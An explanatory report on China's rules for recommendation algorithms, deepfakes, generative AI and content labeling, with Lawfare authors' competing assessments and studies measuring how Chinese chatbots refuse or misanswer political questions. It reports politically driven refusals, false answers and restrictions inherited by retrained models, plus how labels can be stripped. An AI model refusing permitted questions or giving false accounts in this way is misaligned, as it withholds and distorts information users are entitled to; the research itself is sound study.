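# Lawfare on China's Rules for Algorithms and Generative AI, 2021 to 2025

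## What the four regulations require and what Lawfare published about them

Between 2021 and 2025 China issued four binding national rules on algorithms and artificial intelligence. The first governs recommendation algorithms, the software that picks which videos, products or news items a user sees next. The second governs synthetic media, including deepfakes, and the third governs generative AI services such as chatbots and image generators. The fourth sets out how companies must mark AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, is the lead author of all four. China also has other AI rules. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Matt Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, counts more than half a dozen binding national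 regulations.

Lawfare is an American online publication on law and national security. It describes itself as non-profit and non-partisan, with in-house editors and many outside contributors, including officials, lawyers, journalists, academics and students. Lawfare's *Editorial Guidelines* ask for a sharp argument that treats opposing views fairly, so articles present their authors' positions, not the publication's. Some contributors see China's rules as a way to build censorship into AI, while others see a working body of regulation that Washington could learn from.

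### The Algorithm Provisions, in force since 1 March 2022

The CAC published a draft on 27 August 2021 and took public comments until 26 September. The market regulator, the Ministry of Public Security (the police ministry) and the ministry for industry and information technology then joined the CAC. The four agencies released the final text on 4 January 2022, according to *China Takes the Lead on Regulating Novel Technologies*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

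The Provisions bind companies that use recommendation algorithms to provide online information services in mainland China. In the translation by Stanford's DigiChina, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), the definition is broader than the name suggests and includes search filters, rankings, generative algorithms and the dispatch systems that assign orders to couriers and drivers.

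Article 17 requires companies to offer users either recommendations that ignore their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Companies must also let users choose or delete the tags used to personalize their feeds. Article 21 bars sellers from using a customer's preferences or buying habits to set unreasonably different prices. Article 20 requires platforms that dispatch work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that control orders, pay, hours and rewards. Other articles forbid designs that lead users into addiction or overspending and add special duties toward minors and the elderly. The regulation also requires companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and to display content that fits them on front pages, trending lists and pop-up windows.

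Lemert and Runde (2021), in *China Considers Ban on Overseas Tech IPOs*, described the draft for Lawfare two weeks after it appeared. They reported that China's biggest technology companies would have to offer an opt-out, and that regulators seemed to want to inspect the code of proprietary algorithms, though some commentators doubted that officials could understand it. The final text requires every provider to offer an opt-out. It does not list source code among the documents that companies must file, although Article 28 requires them to give inspectors the necessary technical and data support. DigiChina notes that the agencies also removed the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" from the final version.

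Penalties are small. A company that refuses to correct a breach of the opt-out or filing duties faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $16,000 at the 2022 exchange rate) and a temporary suspension of information updates. The articles on price discrimination and gig work set no fine of their own, so regulators must rely on other laws.

### The Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since 10 January 2023

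"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese term for the use of deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to create text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The CAC and the ministries of industry and public security issued the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, according to China Briefing's *China to Regulate Deep Synthesis (Deepfake) Technology Starting 2023*. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The definition already included question-and-answer dialogue, so the rules covered chatbots from the start.

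*Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), as translated in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, places duties on companies that offer deep synthesis services, the firms that supply their technology, users and app stores. Providers must verify each user's real identity, for example through a phone number or identity card, and review both what users enter and what the service produces. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt the user to notify the person concerned and get that person's separate consent, but the provider does not have to get the consent itself.

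Article 16 requires all output to carry a technical mark that does not interfere with use. Article 17 adds a conspicuous label for output that might confuse or mislead the public, such as dialogue that imitates a person, cloned voices, face swaps and realistic immersive scenes. Nobody may delete, alter or hide the mark or the label. The rules also forbid providers and users to make or spread fake news with these tools.

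### The Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023

The CAC and six other agencies issued the rules on generative AI on 13 July 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures*. The other six were the state planning commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security.

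The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including those that reach users through a programming interface. They do not cover a laboratory that trains a model or a company that uses one internally, as long as the public has no access. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can tell other bodies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it.

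Article 7 requires providers to use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must also take effective steps to improve the data's "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Companies that employ people to tag data must write clear tagging rules, train the taggers and spot-check the results.

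Article 4 requires providers to uphold the Core Socialist Values, the Communist Party's official set of national and personal virtues, and to keep out material that incites subversion, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. It also requires them to take steps against discrimination by race, sex, age or health, and to respect privacy and reputation. This mix of political control and ordinary consumer protection helps explain why commentators describe the rule so differently. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of online content, so a chatbot company is responsible for its model's output much as a publisher is for what it publishes. If the model produces something illegal, the company must stop the output, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report the matter.

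### The Labeling Measures, in force since 1 September 2025

The CAC, the National Radio and Television Administration and the two ministries that co-issued the Deep Synthesis Provisions wrote the fourth rule. A draft came out in September 2024, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025). The official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is dated 7 March 2025, and the agencies published it a week later. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies the labeling methods and took effect on the same day as the Measures. Loeb & Loeb's law firm note *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) attributes the standard to a national cybersecurity committee and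 the market regulator.

Earlier rules already required labels, and AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) specifies two kinds. People can see or hear an explicit label: a line of text, a spoken notice or rhythmic signal in audio, a mark on an image, or a notice on a video's opening screen or around the player. An implicit label is stored in the file's metadata, the descriptive information in the file header. It records that the content is synthetic, who provided the service, and a reference number. The measures encourage but do not require digital watermarks, which hide a signal in the content itself.

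Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported in early September that DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, SenseTime and the platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu had introduced measures such as watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools. On paper, China's scheme goes further than the European Union's transparency duties and American companies' voluntary C2PA commitments. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) compares the three and finds that China's is compulsory, has a quantified technical standard and names a liable party at every layer of the supply chain.

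### Algorithm filing and the security assessment

Two procedures connect the rules, and both apply to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning those that can shape what the public thinks or bring people together to act. None of the four texts defines either phrase, so regulators have wide discretion to decide who must comply.

Algorithm filing began with the Algorithm Provisions, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the resulting registry to that rule and the Deep Synthesis Provisions together. It works as follows:

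1. Within 10 working days of starting the service, the company submits its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it intends to publish.
2. The national or provincial regulator has 30 working days to respond. If the materials are complete, it issues a filing number and publishes the entry. If they are not, it refuses and explains why.
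3. The company displays the number on its website or app with a link to the published entry.
4. It reports any change in the filed information within 10 working days, and cancels the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

Read literally, this requires companies to register after launch, and regulators check the filing for completeness, not merit. For generative AI, however, Sheehan writes that in practice companies must register and extensively test their models before the public can use them, and that some waited several months to learn whether regulators would approve.

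The difference lies in the security assessment, which Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires but leaves to other state provisions to define. In the test that Sheehan describes, the company asks its model thousands of questions on "sensitive" political and social subjects, from incitement to subvert state power to age discrimination. The model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 percent of them. The company also screens its training data in a similar way. Regulators then review the results, and under the Algorithm Provisions they can order corrections by a deadline.

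The 90 percent figure does not appear in the Interim Measures. Sheehan explains that Chinese regulators often leave such details to technical standards, which companies and researchers help to shape. The Diplomat (2025) describes an assessment report whose politically sensitive categories included the country's political direction, territorial sovereignty, important historical issues and religion. The same test can therefore include questions about age discrimination and Taiwan, and a single pass rate does not show which kind a model got wrong.

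### One chatbot under four rules

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to offer the public a chatbot that also makes short videos, some of them with real people's faces.

The company does most of its compliance work before launch. The Interim Measures require lawful training data, a security assessment and an algorithm filing. Because the product can generate faces, the Deep Synthesis Provisions also require the company to assess that tool itself or have a professional body do it. Since September 2025 the company must also include its labeling materials in the filing. The app store then asks whether the app offers generative AI and checks those materials.

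When a customer signs up, the company verifies the customer's identity and presents a service agreement that explains the labels. The Algorithm Provisions also apply, since their definition covers generative algorithms. The company has to publish the basic principles of how its system works, and if it adds a feed of recommended videos, it has to provide the opt-out. It may not charge the customer an unreasonably higher price because past purchases suggest a willingness to pay. The gig-work article does not apply because the company dispatches no workers.

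The customer now uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a video of the colleague giving a speech. The company must prompt the customer to notify the colleague and obtain consent. The finished video must show the explicit label on its opening screen or around the player and carry the implicit label in its metadata. A downloaded copy must also keep the explicit label, unless the customer asks for one without it. The company may then supply that copy, with the implicit label still in place, provided that its agreement sets out the customer's labeling duties and that it keeps the logs for at least six months.

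When the customer posts the video on a social platform, they must declare that it is synthetic. The platform must also check the video, and what it must tell viewers depends on what it finds.

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| An implicit label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No implicit label, but the user declares the content synthetic | The content may be AI-generated |
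| No implicit label and no declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI generation | The platform suspects the content is AI-generated |
| None of these | No notice required |

In the first three cases, the platform also adds its own name or code and a reference number to the file's metadata so that the next platform to receive the file can find them.

The third row covers a video whose metadata somebody has probably removed. The Measures prohibit removing it with malicious intent or supplying a tool to do so, but the platform receives only an unlabeled file and has to infer whether it is AI-generated from a leftover mark or from detection software. The Measures set no accuracy requirement for that software. A customer can obtain a copy without a visible notice, strip the metadata and declare nothing. The platform then has only its detector to rely on, and if the detector misses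 the video, viewers receive no warning.

### The Lawfare items

Lawfare's direct coverage of the rules is thin and uneven. It appears to have published no article devoted to the final Algorithm Provisions, the Deep Synthesis Provisions or the Labeling Measures. Two of the four items below are episodes of ChinaTalk, a podcast by the Lawfare contributor Jordan Schneider that Lawfare shares but has no editorial control over. Lawfare has published other work on AI in China, such as *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026), which is about why public argument about AI there is so quiet.

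- 10 September 2021, article: Lemert and Runde on the draft Algorithm Provisions, as one item in a biweekly roundup of US-China technology news.
- 20 February 2023, podcast: ChinaTalk's *AI's Regulatory Future in the US, China, and EU* (2023), with Sheehan and Hadrien Pouget, also of Carnegie.
- August 2023, podcast: ChinaTalk again, with Sheehan on how companies, academics and the public influence Chinese AI rules.
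- 22 December 2025, article: Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, on the Interim Measures and China's wider plans for AI governance.

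## The view that the rules build censorship into AI and spread it abroad

Lawfare's one article about the Interim Measures is a hostile one, published in December 2025 by Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. They argued that China's rules amount to "censorship by design" and that Beijing is offering the rules to the world as a template.

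### The argument

This view rests on how early the controls apply. The Interim Measures oblige a company to apply the Core Socialist Values and the content bans before its chatbot answers any questions, whereas a conventional censor removes an article after it has been written. The duties on training data apply earlier still. Officially they promote qualities such as objectivity, but the finished model also may not challenge the existing order or harm China's image, so companies have to leave politically sensitive material out of the data. A model that never learned about an event can provide little information about it, and users have no deleted post to alert them to the omission.

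The claim about training data is an interpretation, since Article 7 does not mention politics. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, cite Ge Chen, a legal scholar at Durham University, who reaches it by reading the data duties together with the content bans in Article 4. Company practice supports this reading, since the security assessment covers the training data as well as the model's answers. Pan and Xu also quote the CAC's account of an enforcement campaign between April and July 2025, during which the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their filters for politically sensitive content.

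Vague terms such as "social order" and "social morality" widen the controls because officials and courts interpret them broadly, and a company that cannot tell where the limit lies has good reason to block too much. The National Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law add criminal liability for speech that officials think could threaten the Party's hold on power.

On 26 July 2025 China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which presents AI as a "public good for the international community". China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama see an attempt to set the world's rules for AI, and they think democracies are making this easier for China by restricting speech themselves.

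They rank the United States first for free expression in AI, yet they criticize California, Minnesota and Texas for laws against political deepfakes. A federal judge has struck down California's. Colorado's AI Act, which had not taken effect when they wrote, exempted chatbots from its duty of care if their usage policies banned "harmful" content, without defining the word. They also object to the White House order against "woke AI", which requires models the federal government buys to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, though they concede that its operative sections are largely reasonable. In the European Union, they criticize the duty to mitigate "negative effects on society as a whole", because companies may block lawful political speech to be safe.

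Under their alternative, governments could not decide which viewpoints an AI system may express. The law would treat AI-generated content as protected speech, defend lawful but contentious opinions, and contain no official requirement that AI be "unbiased". This position is more consistent than a simple contrast between China and the West, because China's requirement of "objectivity" and Washington's requirement of "neutrality" both invite officials to judge the viewpoints a model expresses. The American requirement, however, covers only government purchases.

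### The six-country study

The article's last-place ranking for China comes from *That Violates My Policies*, a study that Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) led themselves, so it is not independent support for their argument. Legal experts assessed each jurisdiction's laws and policies on AI-generated content against international human rights law. They covered political speech and elections, hate speech, defamation, explicit content and copyright, as well as measures that promote expression, such as AI literacy programs. A higher score means stronger protection of speech.

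| Rank | Jurisdiction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 93.8% |
| 2 | European Union | 91.3% |
| 3 | Brazil | 85.8% |
| 4 | South Korea | 70.0% |
| 5 | India | 58.5% |
| 6 | China | 12.0% |

India scores closer to the United States than to China. But the scale measures only speech, so a rule that protects couriers' pay would not raise China's score.

Chen, who wrote the China chapter of the study by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, found almost nothing in Chinese law to offset the controls. The constitution guarantees free speech, but no court has ever weighed that right against another interest. Providers have no exemption from liability, and no independent body oversees the regulators. Under older speech laws, a defamatory post counts as "serious", and therefore potentially criminal, once 5,000 people have viewed it or 500 have shared it, and AI-generated material can reach those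 numbers quickly. Chen also found that the authorities act quickly against rumors that embarrass the government but often tolerate rumors that flatter it.

### What Chinese models refuse to answer

The same team tested eight chatbots with more than 500 prompts asking for arguments and social media posts on contested issues. The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) found the two Chinese models the most restrictive. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 21.9 percent and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 31.5 percent, while xAI's Grok 4 scored highest at 65.2 percent. The team had first assessed leading chatbots in February 2024, and by April 2025 it found that some had become more open. The improved models it names are from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the trend does not show that Chinese developers relaxed their limits.

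In an independent test, Pan and Xu, of Stanford and Princeton, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in 100 separate conversations per model. They drew the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, and events that censors had suppressed on Chinese social media. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent.

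Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Chinese training data might explain such results without any order from the state. To test this, Pan and Xu compared languages. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was based on a version that predated the Interim Measures. These findings fit the view that regulation matters, but Pan and Xu caution that they have not proved it, and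 ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its lower refusal rate.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a more tightly controlled design. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the English-language requests about China and 24.0 percent of identical requests about a foreign democracy. American models showed a smaller gap, refusing 22.9 percent of the requests about China and none of those about the democracy. The Chinese models also refused more than half of the requests to organize people in support of the government, which suggests that their limits reflect a concern with mobilization of any kind as well as with criticism. When the requests were in Chinese, the gap was much smaller, and the models more often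 evaded a request instead of openly refusing it.

Chinese models also differ from one another. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. The law sets a general duty, which developers evidently carry out in different ways.

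### Influence through other governments

China's domestic rules could shape speech abroad if other governments copied them, but Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama give little evidence in their Lawfare article that any have. They describe what Beijing requires at home and proposes internationally, without naming a country that has adopted the content rules.

*PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) describes the diplomacy in more detail. The 13-point Action Plan calls for a digital governance system centered on the United Nations and based on respect for national sovereignty. It urges countries to protect privacy and data security but does not address freedom of expression or access to information. Several groups of states have endorsed similar language. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, called digital sovereignty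 and the right to development "key" to global AI governance. Two months later the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian security group, declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI.

A government could sign either statement and still let chatbots criticize it. Wang worries that such language makes it normal to put each state's law ahead of international human rights standards in governing digital services. That would make it easier for a government that wanted Chinese-style controls to justify them. This claim is still weaker than the one in the article's subtitle, that China "is exporting its AI governance model".

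### Influence through downloaded models

Open-weight models can carry Chinese restrictions abroad without any government's agreement. The Interim Measures do not bind an American company that runs a Chinese model for American customers. Those customers can still encounter refusals that the model learned in training, because these are part of the downloaded file, but not filters that run on the developer's servers.

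At least some of the restrictions are in the model file itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a raw model how to respond. The two versions differed sharply on topics sensitive in China, while the same comparison for Meta's Llama 2 showed no such difference. The restrictions can also spread from one model to another. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek-R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to models trained on its output.

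Targeted retraining can remove most refusals. In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI tested Qwen3.8-27B, a downloadable model, on Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese and then released a modified version. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), on the news site anoni.net, describes the test, and its Chinese edition reports that the original censored 98 of 113 sensitive questions and the modified version censored 4. The figures are Interpretic AI's own, and anoni.net had found no outside replication by 1 November. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that other developers trained DeepSeek-R1 on factual answers to questions it had previously suppressed, which reduced its political refusals and preserved its reasoning ability.

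Retraining a model for another purpose may leave the restrictions in place. Wang cites research by the China Media Project on a Ugandan chatbot built by adapting Qwen-3 to local languages. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Some companies that deployed a DeepSeek model internationally tried to remove its pro-Party bias and failed, while others did not try.

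American companies use these models too. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a joint report after a seven-month investigation, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists its main findings as wide adoption, low cost, the copying of American models' capabilities, growing dependence and security risk. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how three companies use the technology:

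- Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.
- DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one would take about six months.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding platform, on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.

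The chairs argue that a company that adopts a model also takes in "the influence of those who developed and trained it". They want Washington to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they propose an "AI bill of materials" so buyers can see which models a product contains. The Cursor case supports that proposal, since customers cannot check a model for inherited limits if they do not know the product uses it. But the three companies are better evidence of adoption than of censorship. An assistant that answers questions about a holiday rental will seldom have to discuss Taiwan, and a company that runs Qwen on its own servers avoids any filter on Alibaba's servers.

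Avoiding Chinese models would not remove the problem entirely. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns that products built on many major models may pass on governments' limits on speech. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to make a protest flyer against the King of Thailand and referred to the country's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy.

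### The consumer and labor protections

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama do not discuss the parts of China's rules that protect consumers and workers, such as the articles on opt-outs, pricing and gig work in the Algorithm Provisions. These protections apply regardless of what anyone says about the Party. They do not refute the argument about free expression, because they do not make chatbots any freer to discuss topics such as the Tiananmen protests. But they do mean that "censorship by design" describes the Interim Measures much better than it describes all four regulations.

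One answer is that protective language can serve political control. Chen argues this about the duty to prevent discrimination. Because regulators pursue political speech more aggressively than online abuse and tolerate nationalist insults, Chen expects the duty to give companies another reason to filter opinions while doing little for the people it is meant to protect. Chen also warns that mandatory labels may burden anonymous and artistic work. This reasoning is persuasive for rules about content but hard to extend to rules about delivery schedules or personalized prices, where there is no opinion to suppress. The more serious doubt about those protections is whether regulators enforce them.

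## The view that the rules are working regulation from which others can learn

Doubts about enforcement date from the first draft. Lemert and Runde reported in September 2021 that people were calling the draft Algorithm Provisions a "global first", since no other major country had forced technology companies to change how they recommend and rank content. They quoted Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, who thought China had now gone beyond the European Union in regulating technology. The commentators who doubted the value of inspecting code worried that an official who reads a few lines might not be able to tell what they do within the whole algorithm. Judging whether the whole algorithm upholds "mainstream values" is even harder.

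DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) contains other reservations. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University, gave the example of the video app Douyin, which chooses videos largely by what a person has watched and for how long, so a right to delete personal tags affects only a small part of the system. Toner expected that users' only real choice would be to turn personalization off, and that few would do so. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University observed that the draft did not cover algorithms used by government bodies, and that its top fine for ordinary breaches was 30,000 yuan, about $4,600.

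The doubt about officials' expertise was justified, at least at first. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report on a meeting between the CAC and ByteDance, the owner of Douyin. The officials "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the company's staff had to use metaphors to explain the algorithms.

### Sheehan's case for taking the rules seriously

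Sheehan considers such meetings awkward but probably necessary, because officials discover in them what they do not know. The work Sheehan discussed on the two ChinaTalk episodes shows the same interest in how regulators learn. The notes for the first episode link to Sheehan's paper on the algorithm registry. The second episode, *How China Regulates AI* (2023), accompanied a longer paper on how China makes its rules.

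In that longer paper, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) criticizes foreign commentators who dismiss the rules because the Party can ignore its own laws. He also objects to using the rules as a political prop, as Senator Chuck Schumer did when he warned that China might "write the rules of the road". Sheehan makes the modest claim that a government that rejects what China's rules require can still learn from how they are built and which requirements turn out to be technically feasible.

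Sheehan names information control as the overriding goal. The second goal, which Sheehan thinks foreigners overlook, is to deal with AI's effects on people's lives. World leadership in AI governance comes last, as a "nice-to-have". If China had wanted above all to set an example, it would hardly have started with recommendation algorithms, which received little attention in the international debate. This fits poorly with Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama's picture of a model designed for export. However, Sheehan wrote two years before China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, and China's ambitions may have grown since.

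### How outsiders changed the rules

The Algorithm Provisions began with a dispute over who edits the news. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told an interviewer that the company's news app, Toutiao, did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its readers values. The Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, replied that month that editors were needed even more in an age of algorithms. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Sheehan explains that the Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for promoting a story, but software chose which stories to promote on Toutiao.

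The protections for gig workers have a different origin. Advisers on the regulation told Sheehan that these protections were prompted by "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", an exposé published in the magazine Renwu in September 2020. It drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists. About 6 million people delivered food in China, and Meituan and Ele.me controlled 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms set such short delivery times that drivers ran red lights and rode against the traffic, and some were killed. The article caused a public outcry, and Ele.me responded by letting customers choose to wait five more minutes, which many commentators dismissed as cosmetic. In July 2021 seven agencies told platforms to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of the strictest one, and the CAC's draft followed in August with protections for workers.

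The platforms responded. An engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan in 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan's entry in the algorithm registry describes a system that makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. But both pieces of evidence come from the companies, and Sheehan cites anecdotal reports that the work is still grueling and precarious. Although the government acted on the drivers' complaint, the police often detained the leaders of their strikes.

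Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, influenced the second regulation. Face-swapping videos had made deepfakes a public worry in 2019, just as Tencent saw a market for AI-generated media in its film and games businesses. In a May 2020 report, its research institute called the word "deepfake" unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. Chinese state media had never used the term before, yet the CAC adopted it for the draft regulation in January 2022. Sheehan could not establish whether Tencent lobbied for the term or officials picked it up on their own. The change may also have worked against Tencent. Regulators had previously worried mainly about face swaps, but Tencent's report listed many useful applications, including text generation and image enhancement, and the final regulation covered those too.

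Ministries also bargain over the rules. A bureau of the CAC writes a draft, sometimes after taking advice from more than a hundred experts. It circulates the text inside the agency and then to other ministries, publishes it for comment, and consults the ministries again. When the market regulator signed on to the Algorithm Provisions, the final text gained a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition, most likely at that regulator's request. Sheehan finds the debate on AI rules unusually lively by Chinese standards, but nobody in it proposes anything that contradicts the stated wishes of Xi Jinping, China's leader.

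### A filing system that became a license

China's regulators usually write a rule for one group of applications, see what goes wrong, and issue another. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, tries to cover nearly all uses of AI in one law. The Chinese method lets regulators reuse parts of earlier rules in later ones, as they have done extensively with the algorithm registry.

The idea for the algorithm registry may be partly American. While the CAC was consulting on the Algorithm Provisions, one expert pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies. China's first public entries, in August 2022, gave only a brief, nontechnical description of each algorithm. Companies had to tell the regulator much more in private, including which datasets they had used for training and whether the data contained biometric features. The Deep Synthesis Provisions then extended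 the filing requirement to firms that supply deep synthesis technology to others.

The largest change came in 2023 and did not require rewording the rules. Regulators began to accept a filing only once they were satisfied that the generative model was safe, which made registration close to licensing. In October a standards body drafted numerical tests. Besides the 90 percent pass rate for sensitive questions, the draft required each training dataset to contain less than 4 percent objectionable material. It also limited how many sensitive questions a model could refuse, so that a company could not pass by blocking everything.

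Sheehan presents this history as the growth of a flexible tool, and regulators clearly became more capable. The process also burdened companies, some of which made more than five filings for a single app. Officials also gained the power to keep a product off the market, even though the published filing rules had not changed.

### What consultation changed in the Interim Measures

The CAC's first draft on generative AI, from April 2023, contained demands that no developer could meet. A language model learns from text collected from millions of websites, and nobody can guarantee that all of it is true. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, compared the draft with the final text. These are the main places where the agencies softened it:

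| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services for "the public", undefined | Excludes organizations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in China |
| Training data | Ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve those qualities |
| Illegal output | Prevent the model from repeating it within three months | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no three-month limit |
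| Assessment and filing | All providers | Only services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people |
| User profiles | No profiling based on what users type or how they use the service | No such ban |
| Penalties | Suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, with no mention of termination or fines |

Sun and Zeng think comments from companies such as Baidu, SenseTime and Xiaomi, and from research institutes close to the ministries, influenced these changes. The final text also has three new articles that encourage innovation, and it gives economic and science ministries a larger role alongside the CAC.

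Some clauses became stricter. Users must now obey the content bans too, and the rules apply to foreign services that people in China can reach. Sun and Zeng also read the inspection clause as requiring companies to hand over training data and algorithms, where the draft had required only descriptions.

The consultation therefore changed the rules, mostly in companies' favor. Companies no longer had to guarantee the truth of their data, and they gained more freedom to profile their customers, which is a loss for consumers. Developers could win arguments about what was technically possible, but the political limits, including the duty to uphold the Core Socialist Values, stayed in place.

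### Labeling as a test of whether the rules work

The Labeling Measures are a fairer test of whether other countries can learn from China's rules than the chatbot rules are, because democracies also want people to know when a video is synthetic. The evidence on enforcement comes mainly from an official account and an outside study, which differ considerably.

Yu Yonghe, who heads a technical bureau at the CAC, published the official account of the labeling rules in February 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, services such as Doubao and DeepSeek had labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content in four months, and social platforms had added notices to more than 220 million. In a survey one month after the rules took effect, 76.4 percent of internet users had noticed more labels and 60 percent thought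 the labels helped them recognize AI-generated content.

These large numbers count only the labels that companies applied, so they do not show how much synthetic content went unlabeled. The survey comes from the secretariat of the committee responsible for the labeling standards, which has an interest in a good result. Yu also writes that labeling has reduced the space for false information, but gives no measure of false information before or after.

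The outside study, *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, compares what the rules require of regulators, AI services, distribution platforms and users with what each group did in the first ten months. Its evidence includes enforcement notices, platform policies, technical research and Qian's own checks of content circulating on WeChat and Rednote (the social app Xiaohongshu). Qian does not estimate what share of synthetic content carries a label, so the study can show that failures are common but cannot measure how often they occur.

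AI services generally label their output, but commercial interests affect how they do it. ByteDance's short-video service Dramart offers copies without a visible mark and explains the legal duties that come with them. Its image and video generator Dreamina puts visible marks on free users' output and sells unmarked output to subscribers. Its overseas service Seedance 2.0 leaves out the visible mark by default, and people in China can reach it by using a VPN to get around the national firewall.

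Detection works much less well on social platforms. Taking a screenshot or changing the file format removes the metadata. Commercial detectors identified 91 percent of fully synthetic images but only 55 percent of real images that AI had partly altered. The volume is also large, with Rednote receiving over 9 million posts a day and Chinese users uploading more than 130 million videos a day across all platforms. One CAC campaign removed 960,000 items in two months, though not all were unlabeled AI content. In early June 2026, after another campaign had begun, Qian still found many obviously synthetic videos without labels.

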